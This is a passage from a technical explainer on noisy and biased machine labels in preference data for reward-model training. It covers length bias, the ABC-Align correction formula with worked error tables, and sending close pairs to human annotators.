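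The method therefore estimates how often labellers depart from their own criterion, whatever that criterion is. This helps when the labellers are experts and their criterion is the goal. For the labeller that favours length, the estimate would be 0%, although 14.8% of its labels are wrong. The method would also miss much of a Gaussian-noise labeller's error, because that error looks like ordinary disagreement on close pairs.

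Developers can test an estimator by flipping a known share of labels and checking that the estimate rises by the right amount. Okabe and colleagues set up such a test with 2,714 comparisons labelled by the numerical score, flipping 0, 5, 10 or 20% of the labels. If the labels already contain random errors, the estimate should rise to slightly less than the sum of the existing error rate and the flipped share.

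### Why systematic error needs outside information

Suppose one group of people cares only about quality, while another also wants longer responses and gives length half as much weight as quality. If a labeller for the first group is biased and gives length that same weight, its labels will be identical to those of a perfect labeller for the second group. No filter, loss or estimate that uses only those labels can distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires other information, such as human labels, a program that checks answers, or a developer's prior knowledge that length should not count.

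A few trusted labels are enough to reveal the bias. If accurate annotators relabelled 100 random pairs, they would disagree with the biased labeller on about 15, and the labeller would have chosen the longer response in every one. If the annotators made random mistakes on 20% of pairs, they would disagree with the labeller on about 29, and it would have chosen the longer response in about 22 of those. If the labeller's errors were unbiased, it would have chosen the longer response in roughly half of the disagreements.

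Correcting the bias also takes few human labels in this example, because the approximate reward already captures quality and only the weight on length has to be learned from people. The reward model's labels would save much less human work if it gave the same score to responses that differ in an important way, such as a correct proof and a subtly flawed one, because people would have to supply that distinction themselves.

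### Mixing many machine labels with a few human ones

*ABC-Align* combines the two sources when nobody knows the form of the bias. People label a small random set of pairs, and the machine labels the same pairs and many others. At each training step, Frankel and colleagues calculate three average adjustments to the model: H from the human labels, M from the machine's labels on the same pairs, and M′ from its labels on the other pairs. They then apply

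M + a(H − M) + b(M′ − M)

The difference H − M estimates the machine's bias, and the value of a sets how much of it to remove. If the full bias is B, the remaining bias is (1 − a)B. The last term averages zero and uses the larger set of machine labels to reduce chance variation.

Earlier methods of this type fix a at 1, which removes the bias completely. But H comes from few labels, so it is noisy, and extra machine labels cannot reduce the error below S/n. Here n is the number of human labels in the step, and S is the part of their variance that the machine's labels on the same pairs do not predict. Frankel and colleagues show that with plentiful machine labels the best choice is

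a = B² / (B² + S/n)

which gives an expected squared error of a × S/n. The figures below are an illustration with B = 0.1 and S = 1.

| Human labels per step | Error, machine labels only | Error, bias fully removed | Best a | Error with best a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.0009 |

With ten human labels, removing all the bias makes the error ten times larger than ignoring it. With 1,000, ignoring it is the mistake.

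B isn't known in advance, so the method adjusts a and b during training. To check the values it chooses, Frankel and colleagues trained models at many fixed combinations of a and b, once with an unbiased machine labeller and once with a bias of 0.5. Their method came close to using machine labels alone when the labeller was unbiased, and chose a mixture when it was biased. In both cases its values were close to the most accurate combination, which the methods that fix a at 1 did not reach. Frankel and colleagues also report better results than these earlier methods when training language models of up to 3 billion parameters with few human labels.

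The method treats human labels as the truth, so B is the machine's bias relative to the annotators. If the machine and the annotators favour long responses to the same extent, that error adds nothing to B and the method doesn't correct it.

### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

A developer can also choose which pairs people label. Machine labels are most likely to be wrong on the pairs with the smallest approximate margins, so human labels should correct the most errors there. If the machine labeller has independent normal errors and a noise rate of 25%, sending the closest share s of pairs to people leaves machine errors on (1 − s)²/4 of all pairs.

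| Share sent to people | Machine errors left, random pairs sent | Machine errors left, closest pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 20% | 20% | 16% |
| 30% | 17.5% | 12.3% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 6.3% |

To halve the machine's errors, people would have to label 50% of the pairs if the pairs were chosen at random, but only 29% if they labeled the pairs with the closest scores.

The saving assumes that the annotators make no mistakes, but close pairs are hard for them too. Suppose they have the same 25% noise rate as the machine, with independent errors. On pairs that the machine scores equally, they would be wrong about 30% of the time, compared with 50% for the machine. Sending them the closest 30% of pairs would lower the overall noise rate only to about 21%, and sending them random pairs would not lower it at all.

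Selective labelling can also reduce systematic errors, because human labels add outside information. If accurate annotators relabelled the closest 30% of pairs in the length example, the noise rate would fall from 14.8% to about 4%. But every remaining error would favour the longer response and occur on a pair where the labeller was confident, and this scheme would never show those pairs to people.

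People should therefore label some random pairs, including ones the machine labels with high confidence. *ABC-Align* also needs such a sample, because it assumes the human-labelled pairs are typical of the rest. If people labelled only the doubtful pairs, H − M would measure the machine's bias where its labels are least reliable, and the correction could be badly wrong for the other pairs.
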